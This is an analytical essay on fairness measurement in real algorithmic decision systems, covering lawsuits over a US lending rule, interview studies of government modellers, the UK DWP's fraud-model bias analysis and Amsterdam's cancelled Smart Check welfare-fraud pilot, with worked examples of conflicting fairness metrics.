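The new rule also bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which offer credit to disadvantaged groups. During the impasse, Upstart had proposed such a programme, with lower interest rates for disadvantaged applicants, whom it would identify by neighbourhood. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to collaborate on it.

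Two lawsuits challenge the rule, and both involve participants in the Upstart monitorship. The first began in May with the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Its four plaintiffs include BLDS, whose statistician worked for the monitor. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments are due to finish on 12 January 2027. In the second lawsuit, filed on 29 October, LDF is representing the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court, which it says may well agree with the CFPB.

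## Government practitioners and public-sector constraints

Upstart defended its model by pointing to the investors who fund its loans. A tax office or police force has no investors or profit target, but interviews with people who build models for governments show that other constraints can limit its freedom to give up some accuracy for fairness. These include demands from ministers and finance ministries, legal requirements, and often less money and expertise than a large company has.

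*Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) is the widest-ranging of these studies and one of the oldest. The researchers interviewed 27 people in late 2016, mostly public servants and contractors who built models or managed projects. The interviewees worked in areas including tax, policing, justice and child protection, in five unnamed countries of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states. The United States was not among the five. The researchers took notes instead of recording, because public bodies commonly forbid recordings. They chose to emphasise problems that other researchers had rarely discussed, so the study is a good guide to what can go wrong but not to how often it does.

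In a later and narrower study, *Perceived challenges and opportunities of machine learning applications in governmental organisations*, Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 Dutch professionals, six at agencies that use machine learning and six at agencies that supervise them. The interviews covered machine learning in general, not just fairness. All six interviewees at the agencies that use machine learning were experimenting with models, but only one said that models had become part of the agency's core work.

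### Data that other people collect

A police modeller told Veale and colleagues that a team trying to predict where human trafficking takes place had "produced models that tell us where car washes are". The force had very few reports of trafficking until an intelligence officer received a tip and looked into car washes. After that, the model predicted trafficking at car washes and hardly anywhere else.

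Suppose 5% of car washes and 5% of farms in a region use trafficked workers. Police inspect 200 car washes and 20 farms, and find ten cases at the car washes and one at a farm. A model that learns from the number of recorded cases will rate car washes as far riskier than farms, although the true rates are the same. A fairness toolkit would not reveal the mistake, because it checks the model's predictions against the same records.

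The modeller had a similar problem with data on missing children. One woman called the police whenever her child was out after 10pm, and usually called back half an hour later to say all was well. The model learned that children go missing at 10pm, and the modeller had to remove her calls by hand. In a justice ministry, changes to sentencing altered the mix of people sent to prison, which changed the data used to model reoffending.

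Governments and companies both use data that other teams collect, but governments often have less control over why it is collected. Delfos and colleagues were told that much of the data in Dutch agencies exists because the law requires it to be recorded, and that records of crimes and violations are incomplete. These flaws may also weaken the usual methods for correcting bias. Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, tried such methods on crime-rate prediction with data from Bristol City Council and found that they did not always work. They concluded that neither the model's design nor the choice of metric was the cause.

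### Staff who follow some scores and ignore others

Veale and colleagues heard that officials vary in how willingly they follow a computer's instructions, whereas critics often worry that they will obey without thinking. The former head of a national policing project had used models to direct both helicopter pilots and police on motorcycles. The motorcyclists were happy to ride from one high-risk area to the next and arrest people, because this was the work they had joined to do. The pilots were used to deciding for themselves whether to go left or right, and resented the instructions.

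A modeller in a justice ministry said that staff might use a model's output only when it matched their intuition, and a Dutch data scientist described the same risk. Such selective use can make outcomes unequal even when the model passes a fairness test. If a model recommends 100 people from each of two equally sized groups for a prison course, its selection rates are equal. But if staff accept 90 of the recommendations for one group and 60 for the other, the groups get unequal numbers of places, and testing the model alone will not reveal the difference.

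Some agencies tried to manage how staff used predictions. One policing project let officers choose among several predictions, hoping that they would then use the system. A regional police force asked its ethics committee how to use a list of vulnerable victims, and the committee advised working down the list in order, though professional judgement could still override it. A tax agency hid the reasons for each score from its auditors because it feared they would base their investigations on those reasons instead of the model's results. All three are choices about fairness that no toolkit covers.

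### Models that change hands

Public bodies train people who then move to another agency or leave government, taking their knowledge of a model's weaknesses with them. One manager called their modeller "the single point of failure for the entire force". Delfos and colleagues heard a similar complaint about outside experts, whom agencies hire because they have too few of their own.

Agencies that adopt a model from elsewhere can also lack staff who understand it. A policing project that expanded to new precincts could easily copy its software, but not its working routine. In the original precinct, a knowledgeable person checked each crime map before it reached the patrol planner. Elsewhere, the person doing this job was sometimes not quite qualified. A European tax official worried about a poorer country that was being offered models a vendor had trained on other countries' data. That country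 did not seem willing to pay for staff who could understand or adapt them.

Five of the Dutch interviewees thought that agencies lose control of their work when a third party supplies the model, partly because vendors limit what they disclose. Four said that agencies invested too little in machine learning. One added that an AI project is more likely to win innovation funding than a simpler method that might work better. So a public body may have the budget to acquire a model but not to maintain it, and most of the problems in these interviews appeared after the model was acquired.

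### Explaining a model to managers and the public

A police modeller built a model to predict road collisions. Senior managers were delighted that it looked almost 100% accurate, but only 20% of its warnings were right. Both figures can be true because collisions are rare. Suppose a model checks a million records, of which 1,000 involve a crash, and gives 1,000 warnings, of which 200 are right. It gives 800 false warnings and misses 800 crashes. Those 1,600 errors in a million records leave it 99.84% accurate, although its false discovery rate, the share of its warnings that are wrong, is 80%.

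Several tax agencies chose simpler models than they could have built because their colleagues wanted to know how a model worked. A contractor who scored gang members' risk of involvement in knife crime cut the model from 18,000 variables to eight. The contractor and the police had agreed in advance that about 75% accuracy would be enough, which left room to simplify it. The lender Upstart objected to far smaller losses of accuracy, so a public body can have more freedom than a lender to give up accuracy.

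Public bodies also have to answer to people who can't switch to another provider. When one tax agency's new system began refusing deductions that the agency had wrongly allowed in earlier years, so many people complained that the agency had to build a tool to help call-centre staff explain each case. A national police force invited journalists twice a year to see how its predictions worked.

Interviewees were generally wary of putting sensitive attributes into models, even where lawyers had approved it. One tax modeller kept an informal list of excluded variables that included age and location. A justice modeller avoided home location because it was a proxy for deprivation. The same modeller refused a foreign academic's suggestion to use race, because the data recorded convictions rather than offences and a model could learn which groups the system was more likely to convict. These practitioners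 had thought harder about proxies than the participants in the 2022 toolkit study. But leaving variables out is no substitute for measuring the results, and Veale and colleagues note that nobody had shown mathematically that the informal remedies worked.

### Fairness metrics in public-health research

Metrics also seem to be rare among people outside government offices who build models for public purposes. In *From Awareness to Action* (2026), Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab surveyed 73 people who work on machine learning and public health at Dutch institutions, using questions designed after four expert interviews. The respondents are researchers rather than officials who make decisions about citizens. Only 22% worked at government institutes, while 41% were at universities and 27% at hospitals.

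Two-thirds of respondents checked for bias with sensitivity analysis, which tests whether results change when the data or assumptions change, and about half examined demographic variables. Only 14% used fairness metrics. 72% reported little or no mitigation of the bias they found, and 81% did little or no monitoring. The 16 government respondents reported giving the least attention to defining fairness at the design stage.

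These researchers had no product to sell, and 84% said they would accept a small or moderate loss of accuracy for fairness. Reluctance to lose accuracy can't be the main obstacle unless they are less willing to accept that loss at work than they said in the survey. Lack of training is a more likely obstacle. Half said their organisation had no training on fairness, and none had learned about it from internal training. Altamirano and colleagues treat the figures as exploratory because they had no complete list of such researchers to sample from.

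### When policy has already settled the question

In government, a data scientist may understand fairness well and still be unable to act on it. Beresford (2023), in *Investigating algorithmic bias mitigation in the public sector*, interviewed four data scientists and two policy analysts at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the welfare system. In 2020, they were working on a randomised trial at 26 Jobcentres to test whether claimants who were good with computers could deal with their advisers online instead of in person. The study is about how civil servants approach fairness rather than how they correct an algorithm, because no model was deciding anybody's benefits.

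Job-seekers on Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, may have to spend 35 hours a week looking for work. If they fall short, they can be sanctioned, which means losing payments for a time. The Treasury feared that the online service would be more lenient, and the team had to show that both groups faced comparable sanctions before the trial could go ahead.

Statistically, this is a fairness check. But if advisers sanctioned 5% of claimants in person and 3% online, a fairness metric would accept both groups at 5% or both at 3%. The Treasury's condition allowed only the first, because the government had already decided that sanctions help people into work. Beresford cites research finding that such conditions often fail to help claimants with mental health difficulties, or make it harder for them to find work. The data scientists could equalise sanction rates but had no power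 to reduce them.

They didn't think they should have, either. "It's not for us to decide what we do," one said. When they talked about being ethical, they usually meant following the law, especially on data protection. Other researchers have described this as a way to pass on responsibility. Beresford thought the staff saw it as their duty as civil servants. This seems right, since nobody elected them, but data-protection law barely covers who might suffer from a policy. The policy analysts handled the separate ethics application, and the data scientists weren't sure they had seen all of its early documents.

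Nobody described asking claimants about possible harms. One data scientist worried that people in the online group would be forgotten without regular meetings, while research cited in the thesis suggests that many claimants find the meetings bad for their mental health. The team also had a common problem with relying on data collected by others. Advisers seemed to skip the trial's screening questionnaire for claimants who would obviously not qualify, for example because they struggled with English, and the two groups were no longer comparable.

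Some of these limits would be familiar in industry. A minister wanted results faster, as a product manager might, and approval to use data could take up to six months. Beresford sees a sharper difference in whom the staff serve. Companies can choose their customers, but civil servants may have to weigh the conflicting views of the whole public. They have no good way to learn those views, so they have to imagine them.

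Eight interviews with six people about a trial that Covid-19 cut short are a narrow basis for conclusions about the civil service. DWP was also a partner in the research and helped decide what Beresford could study. It ruled out its fraud-detection work as too sensitive, although press reports on its use of algorithms have most often been about that work.

### The Universal Credit advances model

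DWP has since published an analysis of its best-known fraud model. New claimants who can't wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, and in the year to March 2025 the department paid 1.4 million of these, worth £0.8 billion. The machine-learning model scores requests for fraud risk, and staff review those it flags and decide whether to pay. They don't see the score, and the department mixes in other cases so that staff can't assume every request is suspicious.

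The department did not volunteer this analysis. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom-of-information law to obtain an internal one from February 2024, which showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that a parliamentary committee then concluded that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", and that the department promised to publish its analysis of bias. Companies in the earlier studies also tended to act under outside pressure, though usually from the press.

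The published assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), uses two measures. The first is the selection rate, the share of a group's requests that the model flags. The second is the share of those flagged requests that staff then refuse. The department counts these refusals as correct flags, so the remaining share is the false discovery rate. The assessment divides each group's figure by that of a comparison group, so 1 means equality. It again uses the four-fifths rule, calling a ratio "notable" if it is outside the range from 0.80 to 1.25.

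| Group | Compared with | Ratio of flag rates | Ratio of correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
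| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 is for people over 65, who can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances and made up 0.1% of the data. The results for people aged 55 to 65 are more worrying, because the model flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44 and the flags were much less likely to be right.

The result for non-UK nationals resembles the dispute over COMPAS. The model's flags were about as likely to be right for them as for UK nationals, so it treats the two groups alike by the false discovery rate. But it flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often, so a much larger share of their legitimate requests must have gone to review.

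### A weak test of consistency

DWP called a result "good" if the two ratios moved in the same direction, because a higher flag rate was considered reasonable if the flags were also right more often. The department reported that the results for people over 44 and for non-UK nationals were inconsistent by this rule. It judged the results for couples and for people who reported an illness to be good, because both ratios were below 1 for each group.

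This is hard to accept in the case of couples. The model flagged them almost as often as single claimants, but the flags were only a quarter as likely to be right. The department doesn't publish the underlying rates, but an invented example can illustrate the ratios. Suppose that in every comparison group, the model flags 100 of 10,000 requests and staff refuse half of those flagged.

| Per 10,000 requests | Flagged | Refused | Flagged but paid |
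|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Non-UK nationals | 227 | 110 | 117 |
| Aged 55–65 | 280 | 81 | 199 |
| Couples | 83 | 10 | 73 |

Here, the model sends more legitimate requests from couples to review than from single claimants, even though it flags couples less often. With different starting figures, couples could do slightly better on this measure. If staff refused only 10 of the 100 flagged requests from single claimants, the model would have sent 90 legitimate requests from single claimants to review, compared with 81 from couples. But a flag on a couple would still be right only a quarter as often as a flag on a single claimant, and a test that this outcome would pass is too weak.

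The second measure also depends on staff making the right decision. If they refuse a legitimate request that the model flagged, the analysis counts the flag as correct. The model also learns from the outcomes of past requests, so any prejudice in earlier refusals could affect both its predictions and the test of those predictions.

### What DWP could not test

The UK's Equality Act protects nine characteristics, but the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tested only age, which it can calculate from a date of birth. It asks claimants about other characteristics in an optional questionnaire, but uses the answers only if at least 70% of the relevant people respond. Too few of those flagged had responded. The department has therefore published no results for race, sex, disability or religion, among others.

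A threshold like this is reasonable, but it prevents the department from examining the groups many critics are most concerned about, and the model stays in use. The United States has a related problem. *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the federal government has limited its own data collection for nearly 50 years, which can leave agencies without the details they need to check for racial disparities.

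DWP says that its other three comparisons do not concern protected characteristics and can't be used as proxies for them. An illness may not meet the legal definition of a disability, and a couple may not be married. The department says the same of nationality, even though the Act defines race as including nationality. The 2024 internal analysis had also described disability, marital status and nationality as protected characteristics.

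### Keeping the model

The department decided to keep using the model and retrain it. It judged concerns about discrimination to be minimal, because a person makes every decision and the model was about three times as good at finding fraud as a random check. The median delay for legitimate requests that the model flagged was one day. But the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and people ask for an advance because they are short of money.

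The argument also depends on how much fraud the model stops. In a letter to Parliament, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, DWP's most senior official, Schofield (2025), put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. Schofield argued that all the department's controls together had prevented far more fraud, but acknowledged that the department doesn't run the random checks needed to measure fraud in advances exactly. A lender in the same position would have to compare this benefit with the cost of a fairer model. DWP reports no such comparison, and says it doesn't know whether an effective fraud model could have equal ratios at all times.

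DWP promised to repeat the analysis after retraining the model, which is late to correct it. In its Smart Check pilot, Amsterdam tried to build a fair welfare-fraud model before relying on it.

Outsiders can do little to check DWP's conclusions. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, withholds the model's architecture, its training data and how often it is used. Fraud teams have a reason for secrecy that most product teams lack, because people may learn to evade a model they understand. But Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says that DWP went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

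The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, was able to see classified evidence. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the IMA closed its inquiry without further action, partly because DWP had satisfied it that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". This is weak reassurance, because other variables can act as proxies for nationality. Whether or not nationality was an input, DWP's own figures show a model flagging foreign nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals.

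## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

Unlike the UK's welfare department, which kept a fraud model after finding that it flagged some groups far more often than others, Amsterdam cancelled its model. The city built Smart Check to screen welfare applications, tested it for bias before it affected anyone, and corrected the bias it found. When the city tried the corrected model on live applications for three months, bias reappeared in the opposite direction.

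Outsiders know the case in unusual detail because the city let journalists examine the model. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, explains that EU privacy law barred the city from handing over applicants' records. The newsroom instead sent its tests to city officials, who ran them and returned totals for each group. The statistics below come mainly from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Most of what is known about the people involved comes from *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review story reprinted by the Pulitzer Center.

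### What Smart Check was meant to do

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or make an unannounced home visit. This may delay the first payment. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing.

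Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, its welfare-fraud model, in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them, using a model that was more accurate and less biased than its caseworkers. Officials projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. They also had in mind a recent scandal in which the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants, of childcare-benefit fraud.

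Smart Check calculated a score from 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate contributions from the features, so staff could see what raised a score.

Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the official Dutch list of government algorithms, one enforcement employee would check whether the application needed investigating and another would investigate it. Someone in a different department would make the final decision.

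The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Somebody had already found these applicants suspicious, and the city had labelled more than half of the cases "investigation worthy". Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model would screen a very different group from the one it was trained on. The city also acknowledged that the labels depended partly on subjective judgement. If staff had been quicker to see a problem in a foreigner's file, the model could have learned to do the same.

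### One model under four metrics

Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version of the model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (flagged) | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged, out of the whole group) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
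| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged, out of those flagged) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the measure in the fourth row, because its flags on them were more likely to be mistakes.

Out of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged about 35 correctly and 18 wrongly. For Dutch applicants, the figures were 21 and 14. The rates imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch and 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data were worth investigating. Those base rates differ enough to make the metrics conflict. They are also so high that the data can't have resembled a normal set of applications.

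The city chose to equalise the false positive share across groups. It had considered how being investigated without cause affects people, and wanted every group to bear the same burden. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that metric focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the predictions.

This is a reasonable choice, but it has a consequence that is easy to miss. If p is a group's base rate, then:

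false positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate

In a group with a higher base rate, a smaller share of members have done nothing wrong, so the same rate of wrong flags across the whole group falls on fewer people. If the city had reduced the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.70%, the same as the Dutch share, the false positive rate would have been 13.70/40.3 = 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones. The model would have been fair by the city's metric, but a non-Dutch applicant with a correct application would still have been about 30% more likely to be flagged than a Dutch applicant with one.

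The false positive share does have a practical advantage over the false positive rate, because a city can calculate it by investigating only the people it flags. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) mentions this advantage. The handbook also includes a decision tree from the Aequitas toolkit, which leads to the false positive share when a model can hurt people and the user is concerned about everyone in each group.

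The tree also asks whether the user trusts the labels. The handbook says that people generally can trust them, but Smart Check's labels were partly subjective. Answering "no" would have led to counterfactual fairness, which tests whether the decision would change if the person belonged to another group. The handbook warns that it is hard to get agreement on the assumptions this requires. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology whom the handbook thanks for her help, advises caution with the tree in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), because an organisation has to be able to justify why a metric suits its particular algorithm.

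Even people who know these metrics well mix them up. Lighthouse Reports sometimes calls the false positive share the "false positive rate", although the gap between the groups is 4 percentage points in the false positive share and 18 in the false positive rate. The handbook's formula for equalised odds should compare two error rates but instead gives the share of flags that are correct, so a data scientist who copied it would measure the wrong thing.

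Lighthouse Reports also writes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. The theorem discussed earlier is weaker. When base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, the metrics can't all be equal across groups, but the gaps can all shrink. Suppose a better model had correctly flagged the same 35 and 21 people, but had wrongly flagged only 8 in every 100 non-Dutch applicants and 5 in every 100 Dutch ones. All four gaps would be smaller in percentage points, and the gap in false discovery rates would fall from six points to less than one.

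### Reweighting the training data

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-investigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. In May 2022, the results showed that the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

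The city also measured the bias of its existing process, which organisations rarely do. Caseworkers were biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if it couldn't correct the model, so it tried reweighting, which makes some training cases count more than others. In the standard version, published by Kamiran and Calders in 2012, a case's weight depends on its group and its label:

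weight = (cases in the group × cases with the label) / (all cases × cases in the group with the label)

This is the number of such cases expected if the label were unrelated to the group, divided by the actual number. Suppose a city has 400 past investigations, 300 of people with a Western nationality and 100 of people with a non-Western one. It has labelled 120 cases in the first group and 80 in the second as worth investigating, so half of all 400 cases have that label.

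| | Actual cases | Expected cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 120 | 150 | 1.25 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 180 | 150 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 80 | 50 | 0.63 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 20 | 50 | 2.50 |

After weighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so the model gains less from features that only reveal nationality. But the 20 cases in the last row now count as 50, so any wrong label among them distorts the model's training two and a half times as much.

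Amsterdam probably used this formula. Lighthouse Reports describes changes in the same direction as those in the example, but gives no weights. The city's handbook describes Kamiran and Calders's method without connecting it to Smart Check.

If the city did use it, the method targeted a different quantity from the metric. The formula equalises the share of each group labelled worth investigating, which pushes the model towards equal selection rates. But the false positive share is the selection rate multiplied by the false discovery rate, so equal flagging alone could have reversed the bias. If the first model had flagged 40% of both groups and its false discovery rates had stayed the same, it would have wrongly flagged 13% of non-Dutch applicants and 16% of Dutch ones.

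In the city's tests, however, reweighting seemed to work. The false positive shares for Western and non-Western nationals became almost equal, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between parents and other applicants. The city had tried to correct only for nationality, and a spokesperson later said that it had not considered whether applicants had children in its bias analysis.

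### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 incoming applications. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also failed at its main job, leading to more investigations when the city had wanted fewer. Investigations were about as likely to find a problem as they had been under the caseworkers.

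This second failure would have been a good reason to drop the model even if it had treated every group alike. Investigations burden applicants, and there is little point in spreading extra ones fairly if they are no better targeted than before.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, since problems were so much more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that half of the training cases were worth investigating, and that a score of 0.56 there really meant a 56% chance of a problem, or odds of 0.56/0.44 = 1.27. If only 7% of ordinary applications were worth investigating and nothing else differed, the odds would fall to 1.27 × 7/93 = 0.096, a chance of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. (The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged,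 so the true share may be different.)

A low threshold explains the extra investigations better than it explains the reversed bias, but it could have contributed to both. If many of the wrongly flagged Dutch applicants scored just above 0.56, while the wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants scored much higher, raising the threshold would mostly reduce wrong flags among Dutch applicants. The city could check this with its pilot data by counting the wrong flags in each group at higher thresholds.

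Another possibility is that the applicants had changed. The earlier test used applications from the Covid-19 period, and the pilot took place over one summer more than a year later. A correction fitted to one set of people can be too strong or too weak for another. The city's handbook had warned that data from before the pandemic might predict later behaviour poorly.

The labels may also be part of the cause. A flag counted as wrong if staff judged it to be wrong, and they may have judged differently once the pilot began. The test affected nobody, but the pilot could delay somebody's money. Like the caseworkers, the model in the pilot was biased against women and Dutch nationals. Perhaps enforcement staff cleared people in these groups more readily than others, whether the model or a caseworker had flagged them. Or perhaps the model and the caseworkers both misread something common in these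 groups' applications.

Chance could also explain the gap, because 1,600 applications is a small sample. Suppose half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 of the 800 women and 80 of the 800 men, a difference of about 22%. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 15% of the time. Chance would be a less likely explanation if there were more wrong flags and the same percentage gap. Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for its 22%. Some of the 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed in the Dutch public and semi-public sector wanted guidance on statistical tests for small groups.

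The pilot data can help assess the effects of the threshold and of chance, but they can't separate a change in applicants from a change in how staff judged them. If staff reject fewer flags on non-Dutch applicants than before, the model may have become better at finding real problems in that group, or staff may have become more suspicious of those applicants, and either would produce the same figures. Weerts makes the general point that nobody can tell from a dataset alone whether its labels measure what they are supposed to.

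To find out, the city could have had two investigators judge the same applications without knowing the applicants' nationality. It could also have investigated a random sample of unflagged applications to learn whom the model missed. But Weerts found that organisations struggle to justify random samples. Inspectors feel they are wasting time on people who have almost certainly done nothing wrong, and if violations are rare, the sample must be very large. Random checks would also have subjected more innocent people to the investigations Amsterdam was trying to reduce.

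The journalists' figures have limits too. When the city re-ran parts of its analysis, it could not reproduce the original split between training and test data. The new results for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding would explain, although the overall conclusions were the same.

### Failure without neglect

Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, told the council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the Smart Check pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a model with so much bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, agreed that the city could not say for certain that Smart Check did not discriminate, but he and others on the team would have liked about another year to improve it.

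Other welfare models in Europe had failed in simpler ways. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model singled out vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Most of the product teams in earlier studies wanted to test, but they lacked time, data or the authority to act on the results.

Amsterdam had far fewer of these problems. It spent roughly €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. It had data on applicants' gender, age and nationality. It consulted academics and its own data-protection officer, carried out a human-rights assessment and chose a model that people could understand. It also stopped the project when the results were bad, which may be the best thing it did.

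Despite its good intentions, the city made ordinary mistakes. The mismatch between the training data and real applicants was visible from the start, and even a team with no interest in fairness would have had to deal with it. With another year, the city might have fixed the threshold, but it is much less clear that it would have had labels it could trust. The fairness metrics would still have conflicted.

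### What welfare recipients and critics objected to

In autumn 2021, the city had also consulted its Participation Council about Smart Check. The council's 15 members included benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age, but stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022, it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

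"We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member. She was not surprised to hear that caseworkers were biased too, because the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that did not keep up with the cost of living, constant paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients, none of which a fairer model would have solved.

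De Koning doubted that the whole council would have supported Smart Check, because its members were so afraid of another scandal. He may be right, but that doesn't make the consultation a success, since the city was willing to change the model's variables in response to the council's views but not to give up the pilot. Officials may also misjudge how recipients see such a system. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which people who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers rewarded them for realistic answers. A hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly.

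Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought Smart Check was a bad idea however well the city tested it. He objected to judging people by data about past behaviour, and warned that correcting for nationality might leave women with a migration background worse off. For example, suppose each nationality group has 100 men and 100 women, and the model wrongly flags 10 Western men, 10 Western women, 4 non-Western men and 16 non-Western women. Both groups have 20 wrong flags, but non-Western women get four times as many as non-Western men. De Zwart suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

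Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, complained that officials had told the council about the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin, after years of work. She thought that questions such as when profiling is justified belonged to politics or ethics and were "something you cannot put into a checkbox". A colleague had suggested to her that the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

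### Weerts's argument against optimising for fairness

Weerts makes these objections in technical terms. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asked her to examine whether quantitative methods can measure and prevent discrimination. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in her university's magazine, Cursor, she criticises "naïve optimization", in which developers maximise a model's performance subject to a constraint such as selecting equal numbers of men and women. She says there are "a billion ways" to meet such a constraint, many of them unrelated to the reason for setting it.

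Her argument is general, but Smart Check's figures illustrate it. The first model wrongly flagged 17.68% of non-Dutch and 13.70% of Dutch applicants. The city could equalise these shares by collecting better information and wrongly flagging four fewer non-Dutch applicants in every hundred, or by wrongly flagging four more Dutch applicants in every hundred, which would help nobody.

Weerts would rather look for the causes of a disparity. For example, government models often rely on data from outside organisations. Small providers, such as private landlords and childminders, may submit less reliable records than large housing associations or nursery chains, so their customers may be checked more often. Reweighting might equalise the wrong flags between nationalities, but those customers would still face extra checks. Helping small providers to submit better records would deal with the cause.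 Weerts also suggests that preventing fraud might be better than continuing to pay for a model and the experts it needs.

This is a convincing argument against treating an equal metric as the goal, but a weaker one against using metrics at all. Amsterdam discovered both the first bias and its reversal by counting wrong flags, and without those counts it might have kept the model. Weerts has some sympathy with Amnesty International's view that the government should stop using fraud models, but says she is "still an engineer at heart" and thinks they could work in some cases.

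The city has gone back to letting caseworkers decide whom to investigate. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this was also a choice, since the city's own analysis had found that caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Nobody had systematically tried to correct that bias, according to Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

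## Measuring stereotyping and other harms in language-model products

Teams whose products use large language models, the software behind chatbots and writing assistants, often have nothing as definite to count as the applicants Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged. Large language models produce text in response to a request called a prompt, and the same prompt can lead to different text each time.

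### One prompt, two references

Suppose a manager asks a writing assistant for a one-sentence reference for Maria, an engineer who led the rebuilding of a billing system and finished a month early. The assistant might write either of these:

- "Maria led the rebuilding of our billing system and delivered it a month early."
- "Maria is a warm, dependable colleague who was a pleasure to work with on our billing system."

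Both sentences are fluent and polite, and neither contradicts what the manager wrote. But the second leaves out Maria's main achievement, and an employer might take her for a junior member of the team. A false positive rate can't measure this problem, because calculating it requires a correct answer to compare each output with, and there are many acceptable references. A program that scores how positive a text is might even give the second sentence a higher score.

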